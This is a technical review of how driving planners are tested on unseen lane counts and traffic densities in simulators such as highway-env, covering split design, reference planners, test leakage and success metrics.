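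Chitta and colleagues tested PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that won a 2023 planning competition. On 500-metre routes over real maps, the hard option raised the average number of road users from 125 to 167 and the planner's failure rate from 25 to 39%. On 100-metre routes with many turns, the same option raised the number from 45 to 58, but the failure rate fell from 14 to 11%. These counts can't be converted into vehicles per lane-kilometre without the total lane length, and the model also generates pedestrians and static obstacles. SLEDGE moves only the road users within 64 metres of the ego vehicle and freezes the rest, so the total is a poor measure of how much traffic the planner deals with at any moment.

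### What a paper has to report

Many papers publish too little detail to reproduce their traffic. Wen and colleagues illustrate DiLu's three densities with screenshots. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026), which tests a language-model planner in highway-env, lists three lanes and 20 IDM vehicles in its settings table but no density. The number of vehicles determines how long the column is, not how crowded it is. Readers can recover the density only because a note says that unlisted values follow the simulator's defaults, which means a density setting of 1, or about 14 cars per lane-kilometre. The entry "vehicles_count 33" in Ye and colleagues' settings is even easier to misread. It gives the number of rows in the planner's input table, but highway-env uses the same name for the number of cars on the road.

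The most useful addition would be the number of vehicles per lane-kilometre within a stated distance of the ego vehicle, say 100 metres, measured throughout the drive. It means the same thing in every simulator and would show whether a planner had left the traffic behind. The starting value should be reported with it, along with the lane count and the number of cars.

The same table should include speeds, both at the start and averaged over the drive, because 25 cars per lane-kilometre can be free-flowing traffic in one simulation and a slow queue in another, depending on how fast the cars go and how much distance their drivers are set to keep.

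That distance comes from the driver model. A paper should list the model's parameters even when they are defaults, because defaults differ between simulators. By default, SUMO uses the Krauss model instead of IDM, with random speed changes while driving and a 10% spread in drivers' preferred speeds. Its default drivers therefore differ from highway-env's, even at the same traffic density.

The software version also matters. An older release of highway-env has an "initial_spacing" setting instead of a density setting. highway-env's *Release Notes* (2026) list a repair to "broken seeding" in version 1.8, from March 2023, so the same scenario seed may produce different traffic before and after it. Version 1.12, from July 2026, fixed an error on roads made of several connected segments, such as merges and roundabouts. Before the fix, according to the *Neighbour vehicles* page, simulated drivers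 ignored cars on the next segment, even directly ahead, and crashed more often than they should have. The error doesn't affect DiLu's test, which uses a straight highway with one segment, but it could affect C-TRAIL's scores on merges, roundabouts and intersections.

Variants of the same simulator also differ. The faster version that *Steins;Gate Drive* uses updates the cars' positions 5 times per second instead of 15 and doesn't check whether the other cars collide with one another. EnvPool, a separate C++ rewrite of highway-env, matches the original exactly in tests on an empty road, according to its documentation. Those tests don't show whether it reproduces the original's traffic, so a paper that uses EnvPool should say so.

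## Why planners fail when lanes or traffic change

A planner may crash more often on a crowded five-lane road because its input is unlike anything in its training. The input may also look ordinary, but the planner responds badly because it has had little practice at what the situation requires, such as hard braking. In either case, a mistake can lead to a situation even less like its training. A lower test score doesn't show which of these happened, but some experiments come closer to showing it by changing the traffic while keeping the input format the same.

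### Inputs that change with the road

The default table in highway-env lists the four other cars nearest the ego vehicle. At the start of a drive on DiLu's four-lane road, successive cars are about 10.5 metres apart, so the four rows cover roughly the next 42 metres. On five lanes at density 3, they cover only 25 metres, which the ego vehicle drives in one second. Each car's lane is random, so in (3/4)⁴ = 32% of drives on the first road and (4/5)⁴ = 41% on the second, the table contains no car from the ego vehicle's lane and the planner starts with no data on the car directly ahead.

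A longer table avoids this but can create another problem. Suppose it has 32 rows for other cars and covers the next 200 metres. The four-lane road would fill about 19 rows at the start, and the crowded five-lane road would fill all 32. In an ordinary neural network each row has its own weights, and training does not adjust a weight while its input is zero, because the weight then has no effect on the output. If the last 13 rows were nearly always empty during training, their weights are still close to their random starting values. On the crowded road those weights multiply real positions and speeds, which adds noise to every decision.

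Adding a lane also changes the range of sideways positions. Lanes in highway-env are 4 metres wide, so on a four-lane road no car is more than 12 metres to the side of the ego vehicle. A fifth lane raises that to 16 metres, a distance absent from the four-lane training data. By default, the simulator scales these distances according to road width, so a car one lane over appears as 0.2 on the five-lane road. On the four-lane road, 0.2 meant a car 3.2 metres to the side, which had moved a fifth of the way into the ego vehicle's lane. To a planner trained on four lanes, steady traffic in the next lane can resemble a car cutting in.

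Adding a fifth lane can also change what an action does. In the rightmost of four lanes, choosing "lane right" only makes the car keep its speed, so a DQN planner learns that "lane right" and keeping speed are about equally good there. If the road gains a lane on the right and the scale used for positions stays fixed, the ego vehicle's position in the fourth lane looks the same to the planner, but "lane right" now moves the car, possibly into another vehicle. This follows from the simulator's rules, but how many crashes it causes is unclear.

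### What attention and graph networks fix

Some networks accept any number of vehicles in any order. In a network with attention, the same weights turn each car's row into a short list of numbers, and the network gives each car a score s for its relevance to the ego vehicle. It then averages the lists, using as the weight of car i

weight = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Swapping two cars leaves the average unchanged, and a 33rd car adds one more term to the sum. Graph networks such as GRAD do much the same by passing information along links between vehicles and then combining it. Both designs remove the problem of untrained rows without having to cut the list off after four cars.

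Crowding can still affect the average. Suppose one dangerous car has e^s = 20 and every other car has e^s = 1. With 19 cars on the list, the dangerous car gets 20/38 = 53% of the weight. With 32, it gets 20/51 = 39%, so the part of the network that picks the action receives a weaker signal about that car than it did in training. A network could learn to widen the gap between the scores of dangerous cars and other cars, but training in light traffic does little to encourage this. Attention also doesn't help with unfamiliar values inside a row, such as a sideways distance of 16 metres.

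GRAD's results are consistent with this. Its graph has no fixed order or length, but its success rate still fell sharply on the crowded five-lane road, both in the runs by Wen and colleagues and in those by Ye and colleagues.

### Shorter gaps and late braking

The freeway experiment by Lin and colleagues separates input format from behaviour better than DiLu's test does. Their planner's input is always ten numbers: the distance and speed of the nearest car ahead and behind in each of two lanes, plus the ego vehicle's own speed and acceleration. Extra traffic therefore can't overflow the list or fill unused rows. Yet a planner trained with 0.14 new cars per second succeeded about a third less often at 0.20.

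The traffic model also differed between training and testing. Lin and colleagues trained in SUMO, where cars follow simple formulas, and tested in LimSim, where cars near the ego vehicle plan their own paths. But at the original traffic rate, that change lowered the planner's score by only about one point from its 100% in SUMO. Most of the later drop came when more cars were added.

Some arithmetic shows why denser traffic can expose a habit that was harmless before. Take an ego vehicle at 30 m/s that comes up behind a car at 20 m/s. To avoid a collision it must lose 10 m/s before the gap closes, which takes a deceleration of 10²/(2 × gap). The average gap between cars in the same lane at the start of DiLu's test is about 37 metres, bumper to bumper, in the easiest configuration and 26 metres in the hardest. If the planner waits before braking, the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second:

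| Delay before braking | Braking needed, 37 m gap | Braking needed, 26 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.4 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² |
| 1 second | 1.9 m/s² | 3.1 m/s² |
| 2 seconds | 2.9 m/s² | 8.3 m/s² |

The last figure is close to the limit of an ordinary car on a dry road. A planner that always waits two seconds will avoid crashing on the four-lane road but often crash on the five-lane one. GRAD's late braking in DiLu's test fits this pattern.

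Training on the four-lane road also leaves out the tightest starting gaps. By highway-env's layout formula, successive cars there start at least 9 metres apart, centre to centre. On five lanes at density 3, they start 5.3 to 7.1 metres apart, and one successive pair in five shares a lane. The planner can still get closer than 9 metres during training by catching up with another car, and early in training it often will. But a reinforcement-learning planner collects its training data by driving, so as it learns to avoid close approaches, it collects fewer examples of how to get out of one.

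### How small errors grow

Each drive in DiLu's test has 30 decisions, so a small rise in the risk of a crash at each one greatly lowers the success rate. If every decision carried the same risk, DiLu's fall in success rate from 70 to 35% would mean that the risk rose from 1.2 to 3.4% per decision. GRAD's fall from 69 to 10% would mean a rise from 1.2 to 7.4%.

A poor decision makes the next one harder, so in practice the risk of error isn't constant. Suppose a planner chooses badly 1% of the time in familiar situations, and its first bad choice takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that all its later choices are bad too. Over 30 decisions it makes about 4.2 bad choices on average, compared with 0.3 if errors didn't compound. For a small error rate ε and a drive of T decisions, the expected number is roughly ε·T²/2 instead of ε·T, so bad choices increase disproportionately on longer drives. This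 model is extreme because real planners often recover, but denser traffic leaves less room for recovery.

Imitation planners are especially likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions, because recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation planner on 3,200 nine-second scenes from Boston and ran it in simulated Singapore traffic, where it reached its goal in 42% of drives. A reference planner trained the same way on 3,200 scenes from Singapore reached its goal in only 55%, so most of the failures would have happened without a change of city. Wang and colleagues attribute the reference planner's low score to the small amount of data, and cite earlier work in which compounding errors dominate when data is scarce.

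A planner trained on recordings from Singapore, where people drive on the left, kept to the left in Boston. In one test drive, a car drifted into the oncoming lane and crashed head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four cars had collided and none had reached its goal. The same planner controlled all four cars, so each car's error also put the others in situations unlike any in the recordings.

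Closed-loop reinforcement learning reduces this weakness because the planner encounters the results of its own mistakes and can learn to correct them, but only in the traffic it trains in.

### Training on varied traffic

One remedy is to vary the traffic during training. Lin and colleagues gave each simulated driver different settings but did not change the number of cars. For each new car, the simulator drew a preferred time gap between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, instead of always using 1 second, and a top speed between 7.33 and 9.33 m/s, instead of always using 8.33. Acceleration, braking and eagerness to change lanes also varied.

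A planner trained in this traffic kept its success rate when the roads filled up:

| Road | New cars per second | Trained with identical drivers | Trained with varied drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.14 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Freeway | 0.18 | 93.9% | 99.8% |
| Freeway | 0.20 | 66.5% | 99.9% |
| Merging road | 0.56 | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| Merging road | 0.72 | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Merging road | 0.89 | 91.9% | 98.2% |

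Training with varied drivers helped the planner a lot with new traffic densities, even though density stayed the same throughout training. Varied drivers probably create dense patches. At about 8 m/s, a driver who keeps half a second behind the next car leaves about 4 metres less space than one who keeps a full second, and cars queue behind a slow car. The planner would then have met short gaps even at the original insertion rate.

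Lin and colleagues also retrained the planner several times, each time with one driver setting fixed, and tested the results in varied traffic. Fixing the top speed did the most harm, reducing success from 99.4% to 89.9% on the freeway and from 99.3% to 65.0% on the merging road. This fits the idea that slow cars and queues matter, but the idea remains a guess because they didn't repeat the experiment at higher densities.

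On the merging road, in SUMO's ordinary traffic with identical drivers, the planner trained on varied drivers succeeded in 91.6% of drives, compared with 98.5% for the planner trained on identical drivers. Lin and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the sudden drop between 0.18 and 0.20 could be specific to one trained network, and another might have failed earlier or later.

In PGDrive, Li and colleagues trained one planner at a traffic density of 0.1 and another at densities drawn from 0 to 0.4. The second did better at every density they tested, including 0.5 and 0.6, which were outside both planners' training. The variety of densities may not be the reason, because the second planner also trained at an average density of 0.2, twice that of the first, and so had more practice in heavy traffic. Testing a third planner trained only at 0.4 would have helped to separate the two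 explanations.

The larger PGDrive experiment varied the roads. Li and colleagues trained planners on seven sets of random maps, ranging from one map to 1,000, and tested them all on the same unseen maps. They used two algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the planner for keeping some randomness in its actions, and repeated every experiment five times. Planners trained on a single map did much worse on the new maps than on their own. As the number of training maps grew, success on the new maps rose until it matched success on the training maps, and crashes became rarer. The paper plots these results without listing the values, so the exact gain is hard to determine.

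As the number of training maps grew, the generalisation gap shrank, partly because success on unseen maps rose and partly because success on the training maps fell. A planner can memorise one map, but with a thousand it must rely on general rules. The change in the gap therefore overstates the improvement, and success on unseen maps is a better measure.

Li and colleagues also tested whether training on separate pieces of road prepares a planner for combinations of them. They trained one planner on 300 maps with one block each, such as a curve or a roundabout, and another on 100 maps with three blocks each. Both mastered their training maps, but the first did worse than the second on new three-block maps, even though it had trained on just as many blocks. Similarly, a planner trained on empty five-lane roads and crowded four-lane roads may be unprepared for crowded five-lane roads.

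Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, repeated the map experiment in their newer simulator and found the same pattern. They then tested the planners trained on generated maps in 100 scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, and training on more generated maps didn't help. In another experiment, they trained planners on a mix of 100 generated and recorded scenes, and success on the Waymo scenes rose with the share of recorded ones. More variety in training helps with the kinds of change it covers, and random road blocks evidently left out something that matters in recorded traffic.

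### From one lane to several

Researchers who use automated cars to smooth traffic have worked with changing lane counts for longer. Human drivers tend to overreact when the car ahead slows down, and the overreaction grows from car to car until one stops. A few automated cars that keep a steadier speed can damp these stop-and-go waves. Much of this work uses a single-lane ring road, which takes little compute to simulate and reliably produces waves.

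FollowerStopper, a hand-designed planner, eliminated stop-and-go waves in a test with real cars on a single-lane ring road, where less than 5% of the cars used it. Traffic Technology Today reported that when researchers at the University of Western Australia simulated several of these cars on a two-lane road, they made traffic less stable. FollowerStopper leaves a large gap to absorb the waves, and on two lanes human drivers cut into that gap, which sets off new waves. The failure shows that a planner's behaviour can depend on the lack of a second lane even when its input includes no information about lanes. Overfitting can't explain it, because FollowerStopper was never trained.

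Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*, trained planners on single-lane rings and moved them, without further training, to a simulated mile of the multi-lane I-210 freeway in Los Angeles, where they controlled 5% of the cars. The planners received the same kinds of input on both roads: the ego vehicle's speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed, over the last several seconds. On the freeway, planners trained on the plain ring followed too closely and kept passing traffic waves on to the cars behind.

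Kreidieh and colleagues fixed much of this without adding a lane to the ring. During training, they inserted cars at random into gaps and removed others, which affected the planner much as lane changes would. When insertions were about as frequent as lane changes on the simulated freeway, the planners dissipated most of the waves there. At four times that frequency, the planners became too cautious and left large gaps even in light traffic, which lowered average speed and the number of cars the road could carry.

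The ring itself caused a second problem. On a short ring, a car influences the traffic ahead of it because the effect of its braking travels backwards around the ring. A planner can learn to exploit this, but the strategy doesn't work on an open road. Kreidieh and colleagues therefore started with one automated car on a small ring and moved the planner to longer rings with up to four automated cars. Most of the benefit on the freeway came from going from one automated car to two.

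In *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction*, Zhang, Macke and colleagues began with a single-lane road with a merging ramp. They trained 30 planners, each with a different combination of traffic flow, share of automated cars and placement of those cars, then tested them across many conditions. The most robust planner had trained with the heaviest flow, 2,000 cars per hour, with 30% automated cars at random positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy flow gives more varied practice because it produces both packed and sparse stretches of road, while light flow produces mostly sparse ones. DiLu was tested in the harder direction, from lighter traffic to heavier.

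The best planner also worked on a two-lane road. When it controlled 10% of the cars in the right lane, more cars per hour got through than with human drivers alone, at every flow tested. One reason is that the right lane became less congested, so fewer drivers moved left and disturbed traffic there. But the left lane had no automated cars, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether any planner could reduce congestion by controlling cars in that lane.

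These successes are encouraging but easier to achieve than success in DiLu's test. The smoothing planners choose only how hard to accelerate or brake, so an extra lane affects them mainly through cars that cut in or leave. A planner in highway-env must also decide when to change lanes. The smoothing studies also use different measures, traffic flow and delay, so a good result in them gives little information about collisions.

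### Self-play and generated traffic

In self-play, copies of one planner control all the cars in the simulation, so the traffic changes as the planner learns. The planner can't overfit to a fixed formula for how other cars drive, but it may get used to drivers who behave exactly as it does.

Wang and colleagues used self-play to adapt their Boston planner to Singapore. They took 3,200 pieces of the Singapore map and generated eight traffic scenes on each, using only the speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic density. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or leaving the road. A further penalty kept the planner close to the imitation planner, so that it would still drive roughly like a person. After a billion steps of interaction, its success rate in Singapore had risen from 42% to between 87 and 94%, depending on the saved version of the planner.

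When Wang and colleagues trained the planner with self-play in Boston and tested it in Singapore, it did better than the original planner but far worse than the version trained with self-play on Singapore's roads. Self-play therefore did not give the planner skills general enough to make training on the new map unnecessary.

One study examined the effect of wrong density estimates by generating training traffic with too few or too many cars, then testing the planner in ordinary Singapore scenes. Moderate errors made almost no difference, but large ones clearly lowered the success rate. A planner can apparently tolerate some mismatch in density between training and test if the training traffic stays within a plausible range.

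This tolerance can't be assumed to carry over to DiLu's test, where traffic was much denser. A typical generated scene had four cars on about 10 kilometres of lane, or 0.36 cars per lane-kilometre, compared with 24 to 32 in DiLu's configurations. Real cars bunch together on the same streets, so the test scenes were more crowded than that average suggests, but collisions were still a minor problem. The original Boston planner failed in 57.7% of its Singapore drives, but only 3.9% of drives involved a collision. In 36% the car left the road, and in most of the other failures it ran out of time. Self-play mainly improved the planner's handling of unfamiliar roads, cutting the share of drives that left the road to 0.9%.

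## Choosing the seen and unseen configurations

Before training starts, researchers split the configurations into seen ones, which the planner may learn from, and unseen ones, which they hold back for the test. DiLu's split changes the lane count and the density together, so researchers can't tell which change lowered a score. They also can't tell from this split whether a planner trained on the unseen configurations would have scored any better.

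### Changing one thing at a time

A researcher can separate the effects of lane count and traffic density by testing every combination of them. The success rates below are invented and describe a planner trained on four lanes at 24 vehicles per lane-kilometre, roughly the density of DiLu's four-lane road.

| Success rate (%), invented | 16 vehicles per lane-km | 24 vehicles per lane-km | 32 vehicles per lane-km |
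|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lanes | 90 | 84 | 72 |
| 4 lanes | 96 | 90 (seen) | 78 |
| 5 lanes | 90 | 81 | 54 |

A test like DiLu's would produce only the 90% and 54% scores, a drop of 36 points. In the grid, the extra lane alone lowers the score by 9 points (90 to 81), and the extra traffic alone lowers it by 12 (90 to 78). If these drops added up, the planner would score 69% on the crowded five-lane road. It scores 54%, so the other 15 points come from the combination. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the other. It could arise if the planner misjudges cars in the fifth lane but rarely needs to change lanes until traffic is heavy.

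The main effect of a change is its average effect over all values of the other factor. Averaged over the three densities, the planner scores 88% on four lanes and 75% on five, so the main effect of the fifth lane is a loss of 13 points. But the loss is 6 points in light traffic and 24 in heavy traffic, which is a reason to publish the score for every combination of lane count and density.

The number of vehicles per lane-kilometre must stay constant within each column. Kou and colleagues added lanes to PADriver's road without changing the density setting, but in highway-env this also reduces the traffic in each lane, so they changed both lane count and density.

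### Difficulty and failure to generalise

Dense traffic is harder for every driver. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, has a similar problem in one of its tasks, which is to find wheat heads in photographs. The training images come from Europe and the test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to pick out, so if a model does worse on the test fields, part of the drop may be because those fields are harder. Comparing it on the same test fields with a model trained on similar fields controls for this.

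For a driving planner, the second model is a reference planner trained directly on the unseen configuration. The generalisation gap then has two parts:

gap = (seen score − reference score) + (reference score − unseen score)

The seen and unseen scores belong to the planner under test, and the reference score is what the reference planner achieves on the unseen configuration. The first bracket measures difficulty, and the second measures failure to generalise. Here are three cells of the invented grid again, with invented reference scores:

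| Unseen configuration | Tested planner | Reference planner | Difficulty | Failure to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 lanes, 24 per lane-km | 81 | 90 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 lanes, 32 per lane-km | 78 | 80 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 lanes, 32 per lane-km | 54 | 75 | 15 | 21 |

The drop on the five-lane road at 24 vehicles is entirely a failure to generalise, and training on more lane counts might fix it. The drop on the crowded four-lane road is nearly all due to the harder driving conditions, so varied training would help little there.

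The test data in *WILDS* was too scarce to train a reference model on alone. For the wheat task, the reference model trained on a mixture of European and North American images and scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model trained on European images. A simulator removes this obstacle because generating five-lane traffic takes only computing time. But Wen and colleagues prepared DiLu and GRAD only on the four-lane road, so we can't tell how much of GRAD's 59-point drop came from the difficulty of the test setting and how much from failure to generalise.

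A reference planner should use the same algorithm and the same amount of training as the planner under test, but the planner under test can still outscore it. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), planners trained on Waymo's recorded scenes left the road less often in nuPlan, another collection of recorded driving, than planners trained on nuPlan. However, planners trained on nuPlan earned less reward and succeeded less often on Waymo's more diverse scenes than planners trained on Waymo. Swapping the seen and unseen sets can therefore change the conclusion.

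Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop into parts without retraining the model. They train a second model to guess whether a case came from the training data or the test data, and treat the cases it can't place as common to both. Comparing errors on these common cases with errors on the rest splits the drop into three parts:

- hard cases that occurred in training but are more frequent in the test
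- cases that look the same but now have different outcomes
- cases that were rare or absent in training

For driving, this could work for traffic density, because a 30-metre gap to the car ahead occurs in both light and heavy traffic. It would fail for lane count if the second model received the number of lanes, because the model could then identify which road every case came from. A researcher would have to describe each situation by features that both roads share, such as gaps and closing speeds.

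### Giving each changed drive a twin

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator, 219 metres long on average, to hold everything fixed except the change being tested. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road, traffic and goal, but one contains a deliberate change. There are 17 kinds of change. For example, an animal might cross the road where a pedestrian crosses in the other route, or parked cars might stand at odd angles.

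They tested seven learned driving systems, three times each, and report an average relative drop in success rate of 22.8%. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the same test, writes the relative drop as 100 × (changed − unchanged) / unchanged. In percentage points, the average drop is 15. The choice of measure matters when systems start from different success rates. TCP fell from 39.1 to 31.4% and HiP-AD from 70.7 to 56.7%, so both lost about 20% of their starting score, but HiP-AD lost almost twice as many points.

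Paired routes can still differ in difficulty, because an unfamiliar obstacle may also be harder to steer around. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore ran a rule-based planner that gets exact information from the simulator, after extending it to handle the new situations. Its success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the changed routes are solvable. The success rate of PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that also receives exact object positions, fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. In construction-site scenes, its score dropped from 100 to 0 when the traffic cones were removed and only the large warning sign remained.

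The gap formula gives PlanT a negative difficulty term here, 85.0 − 95.3 = −10.3 points, because the rule-based planner scores higher even on familiar routes. When the reference is a different kind of planner, it makes more sense to subtract the reference's own drop. PlanT lost 27.0 points and the rule-based planner lost 1.7, leaving about 25 points that the rule-based planner's drop doesn't account for.

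A paired test of lane count would put the same cars in the first four lanes of a four-lane and a five-lane road, then fill the fifth lane at the same density. Keeping the scenario seed and changing highway-env's lane setting doesn't do this, because the simulator then picks different lanes and spacings for the cars.

### Between the trained values and beyond them

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes three kinds of test by where the test values lie relative to the training values. Suppose a planner trains on three and five lanes in light traffic, and on three lanes in heavier traffic. Testing it on four lanes in light traffic is interpolation, because four lies between the trained lane counts. Testing it on five lanes in heavier traffic is combinatorial interpolation, because the planner has trained on both values but never together. Testing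 it on six lanes is extrapolation, because six is outside the trained range.

DiLu's split has only one seen configuration, so it can't test interpolation, and both unseen configurations extrapolate in lane count and density at once. The survey suggests that standard reinforcement learning is unlikely to work in such cases, because training provides no information about how to act at values outside the training set. GRAD's collapse on five lanes is consistent with this, but it doesn't show how a reinforcement-learning planner would perform after training on several lane counts.

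Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made an early systematic comparison of how well algorithms generalise on six simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each task had a version with fixed physical parameters, a version that drew them at random from a range, and an extreme version that drew them from outside that range. Extrapolation was harder than interpolation. Two standard algorithms interpolated fairly well after training on varied parameters, and generalised better than variants designed to generalise. The extreme version moves every parameter out of range together, so, like DiLu's split, it can't show which parameter caused a drop in performance.

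An unseen configuration can also be easier than the seen one. The planner in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained in a simulated town with 20 other vehicles and succeeded in 57% of drives there. It succeeded in 33% of drives with 40 vehicles and 70% on empty roads. Testing only on empty roads would give a gap of −13 points, which would be poor evidence of generalisation.

Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, trained an imitation planner on city streets and roundabouts in Parma and tested it on motorways and unfamiliar streets. It collided in 3.75% of 400 drives on seen roads and in 2.75% of drives on unseen ones. They attribute the lower rate to motorways requiring fewer difficult decisions, and report that the planner had more trouble staying centred in its lane at motorway speed. The unseen test had only 100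 drives, so a rate of 2.75% is impossible, and one collision would change the rate by a full percentage point. The lower rate is weak evidence that the planner learned to drive on motorways.

C-TRAIL's split mixes several kinds of shift. Some of its unseen highways have the same four lanes as the training road, but they aren't necessarily easier than the five-lane ones. By highway-env's layout formula, they start with about 36 vehicles per lane-kilometre, against 32 for five lanes at the same density setting. For roundabouts and intersections, Cui and colleagues raised the density but kept the lane count the same. They also report unseen results for two sets of recorded traffic, which have no lane or density setting to change and fall outside their definition of "unseen". C-TRAIL's small average loss over the six scenarios therefore doesn't show how much it loses from an added lane.

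### Splitting recorded traffic

Researchers can't add lanes to recorded scenes, but they can sort the scenes and hold back one end of the range for testing. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* with about 45,000 scenes recorded by Waymo. They tested models that predict where a vehicle will go, not closed-loop planners, but the splitting method would suit planners too.

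Each of the three splits uses 70% of scenes for training, 15% for checking the model on familiar scenes and 15% for the test. The first tests on the scenes that a formula scores as most relevant to safety. The second tests on the scenes with the most "background" road users, meaning those that don't affect the ego vehicle's decision. The third turns each road layout into a graph of connected lanes, groups similar graphs into ten clusters and tests on the most distinctive clusters. These are mostly long, straight roads, simpler than the training roads.

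Navarro and colleagues also split the scenes at random as a control, and average prediction errors then differed by less than 1% between familiar and test scenes. The clustered split raised the average error in a vehicle's predicted final position by 13%, even though the test roads were simpler.

Their results also show why a small gap can mislead. A basic model given neither a map nor the positions of other road users improved by about 5% on the clustered test roads, while the stronger Wayformer model got 8% worse. Wayformer's error was still 2.9 metres, compared with 7.7 metres for the basic model.

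The background split has the same problem as DiLu's test. It holds out the busiest scenes but deletes their background road users before testing, so a larger error could come from either the busy scenes or the deletions. Testing the same scenes without the deletions would separate the two effects.

### Tuning on the test roads

Leakage happens when information about the unseen configurations influences the planner before the test. This can happen even if the planner never trains on them, for example if a researcher looks at the five-lane results and then adjusts a reward, a prompt or a braking threshold.

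Suppose a researcher saves ten versions of a planner during training, runs each for 20 drives on the unseen road, and reports the best success rate. If every version has a true success rate of 50%, the measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The highest of the ten will average about one and a half standard deviations above the true rate, so the researcher will report a success rate of about 67% on average because of chance.

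Retesting the winner on fresh scenario seeds would correct this, because its score would fall back to about 50%. Fresh seeds don't help when the versions really differ, because the researcher has then picked the one that happens to suit five lanes. *WILDS* solves this with a third set of data, used only for tuning, that is shifted in a similar way to the test set but distinct from it. A planner trained on four lanes could be tuned on three crowded lanes and tested on five.

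Leakage can also build up over several papers. DiLu's configurations have been public since 2023, so anyone designing a planner for this test knows which lane counts and traffic densities it uses. Adding a configuration that earlier papers haven't used would show whether the design works beyond those settings.

### What "unseen" means for a language model

All 40 stored examples that DiLu used in its comparison with GRAD came from the four-lane road, but its language model's training data presumably included text about motorways with five or more lanes. The training data of newer language models may also include the DiLu paper and its published code, which describe the test itself. For a planner built on a language model, "unseen" can only mean that no stored example, prompt wording or fine-tuning data came from the configuration.

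The prompt can also contain information about the change. The example prompt in Cui and colleagues' paper describes the road as a four-lane highway. If that number changes for the test, a language model can connect the new number with what it learned about wider roads in training. GRAD, which learned to drive only on four lanes, has no such knowledge. Comparing DiLu with GRAD is therefore partly a comparison of planners with different amounts of prior exposure.

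Gerstenecker and colleagues sensibly allow any general pretraining and forbid only training on their new scenarios, because nobody can realistically trace what a large model has learned from. Pretraining did not guarantee success in their test. SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained model of images and text, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%.

Stored examples can also affect whether a test configuration counts as unseen. Wen and colleagues tested DiLu with 20 examples from highway-env and with 20 from CitySim, a set of real traffic recordings. DiLu's performance dropped less with the CitySim examples when it moved from the four-lane road to the crowded five-lane one. The CitySim examples may simply be better, but if any of the recordings show a five-lane road, the five-lane test is no longer strictly unseen.

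Running the planner with an empty store on every configuration, as Chen and colleagues did with RESPOND, gives a baseline for its performance before any practice.

### A split that one laboratory could run

The following split covers interpolation, new combinations and extrapolation in highway-env. The last column converts each density into the simulator's own setting.

| Use | Lanes | Vehicles per lane-km | Density setting |
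|---|---|---|---|
| Training, and testing with fresh traffic | 3 | 12 | 0.85 |
| Training, and testing with fresh traffic | 3 | 18 | 1.28 |
| Training, and testing with fresh traffic | 5 | 12 | 1.11 |
| Tuning only | 2 | 21 | 1.13 |
| Test between trained values | 4 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Test of a new combination | 5 | 18 | 1.66 |
| Test with more lanes | 6 | 12 | 1.17 |
| Test with denser traffic | 3 | 24 | 1.71 |
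| Test with both | 6 | 24 | 2.35 |

Testing three and six lanes, each at 12 and 24 vehicles per kilometre per lane, shows the separate effects of lane count and density and their interaction. These densities are lower than DiLu's so that cars start without overlapping, even on six lanes, and simulated drivers start close to the distance they want, which makes the density change less during the drive. The number of cars should vary from 36 on the emptiest road to 144 on the fullest, so that the traffic is about a kilometre long in every configuration. The scale for sideways positions and the number of rows in the input table should stay the same throughout.

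Each of the five unseen test configurations needs its own reference planner. The simulator's own traffic rules should also drive the ego vehicle once from every starting position. This takes very little compute and identifies starts that may be impossible to survive. A training run of 600,000 decisions would take about 12.5 hours at the speed of highway-env's sample script. Training the main planner and the five references five times each makes 30 runs, or 375 hours, which is nearly 16 days on one laptop or about two days on eight. Training on crowded roads would take somewhat longer.

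A language-model planner takes longer to test than to train. C-TRAIL takes 14 to 18 seconds per decision, so a 30-decision drive takes about eight minutes to run, and 100 drives on each of the eight training and test roads would take about four and a half days. Its reference planners need only a new store of examples from each unseen road, not retraining, and their 500 test drives would add just under three days.

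## What is scored

DiLu counts a run as a success if the car makes 30 one-second decisions without a collision. This definition is the same on four lanes and on five, and a program can check it. But it doesn't measure how far the car travelled, so a planner can raise its score by staying away from the traffic.

### Definitions of success

Drives in highway-env have no destination, but in simulators that set one, success can mean reaching it. *DriveVLM-RL* counts a drive as a success if the car reaches its destination, and reports collisions separately. *DriveMind* (2025), which tests a planner in CARLA, counts a drive as a success only if the car arrives without a collision.

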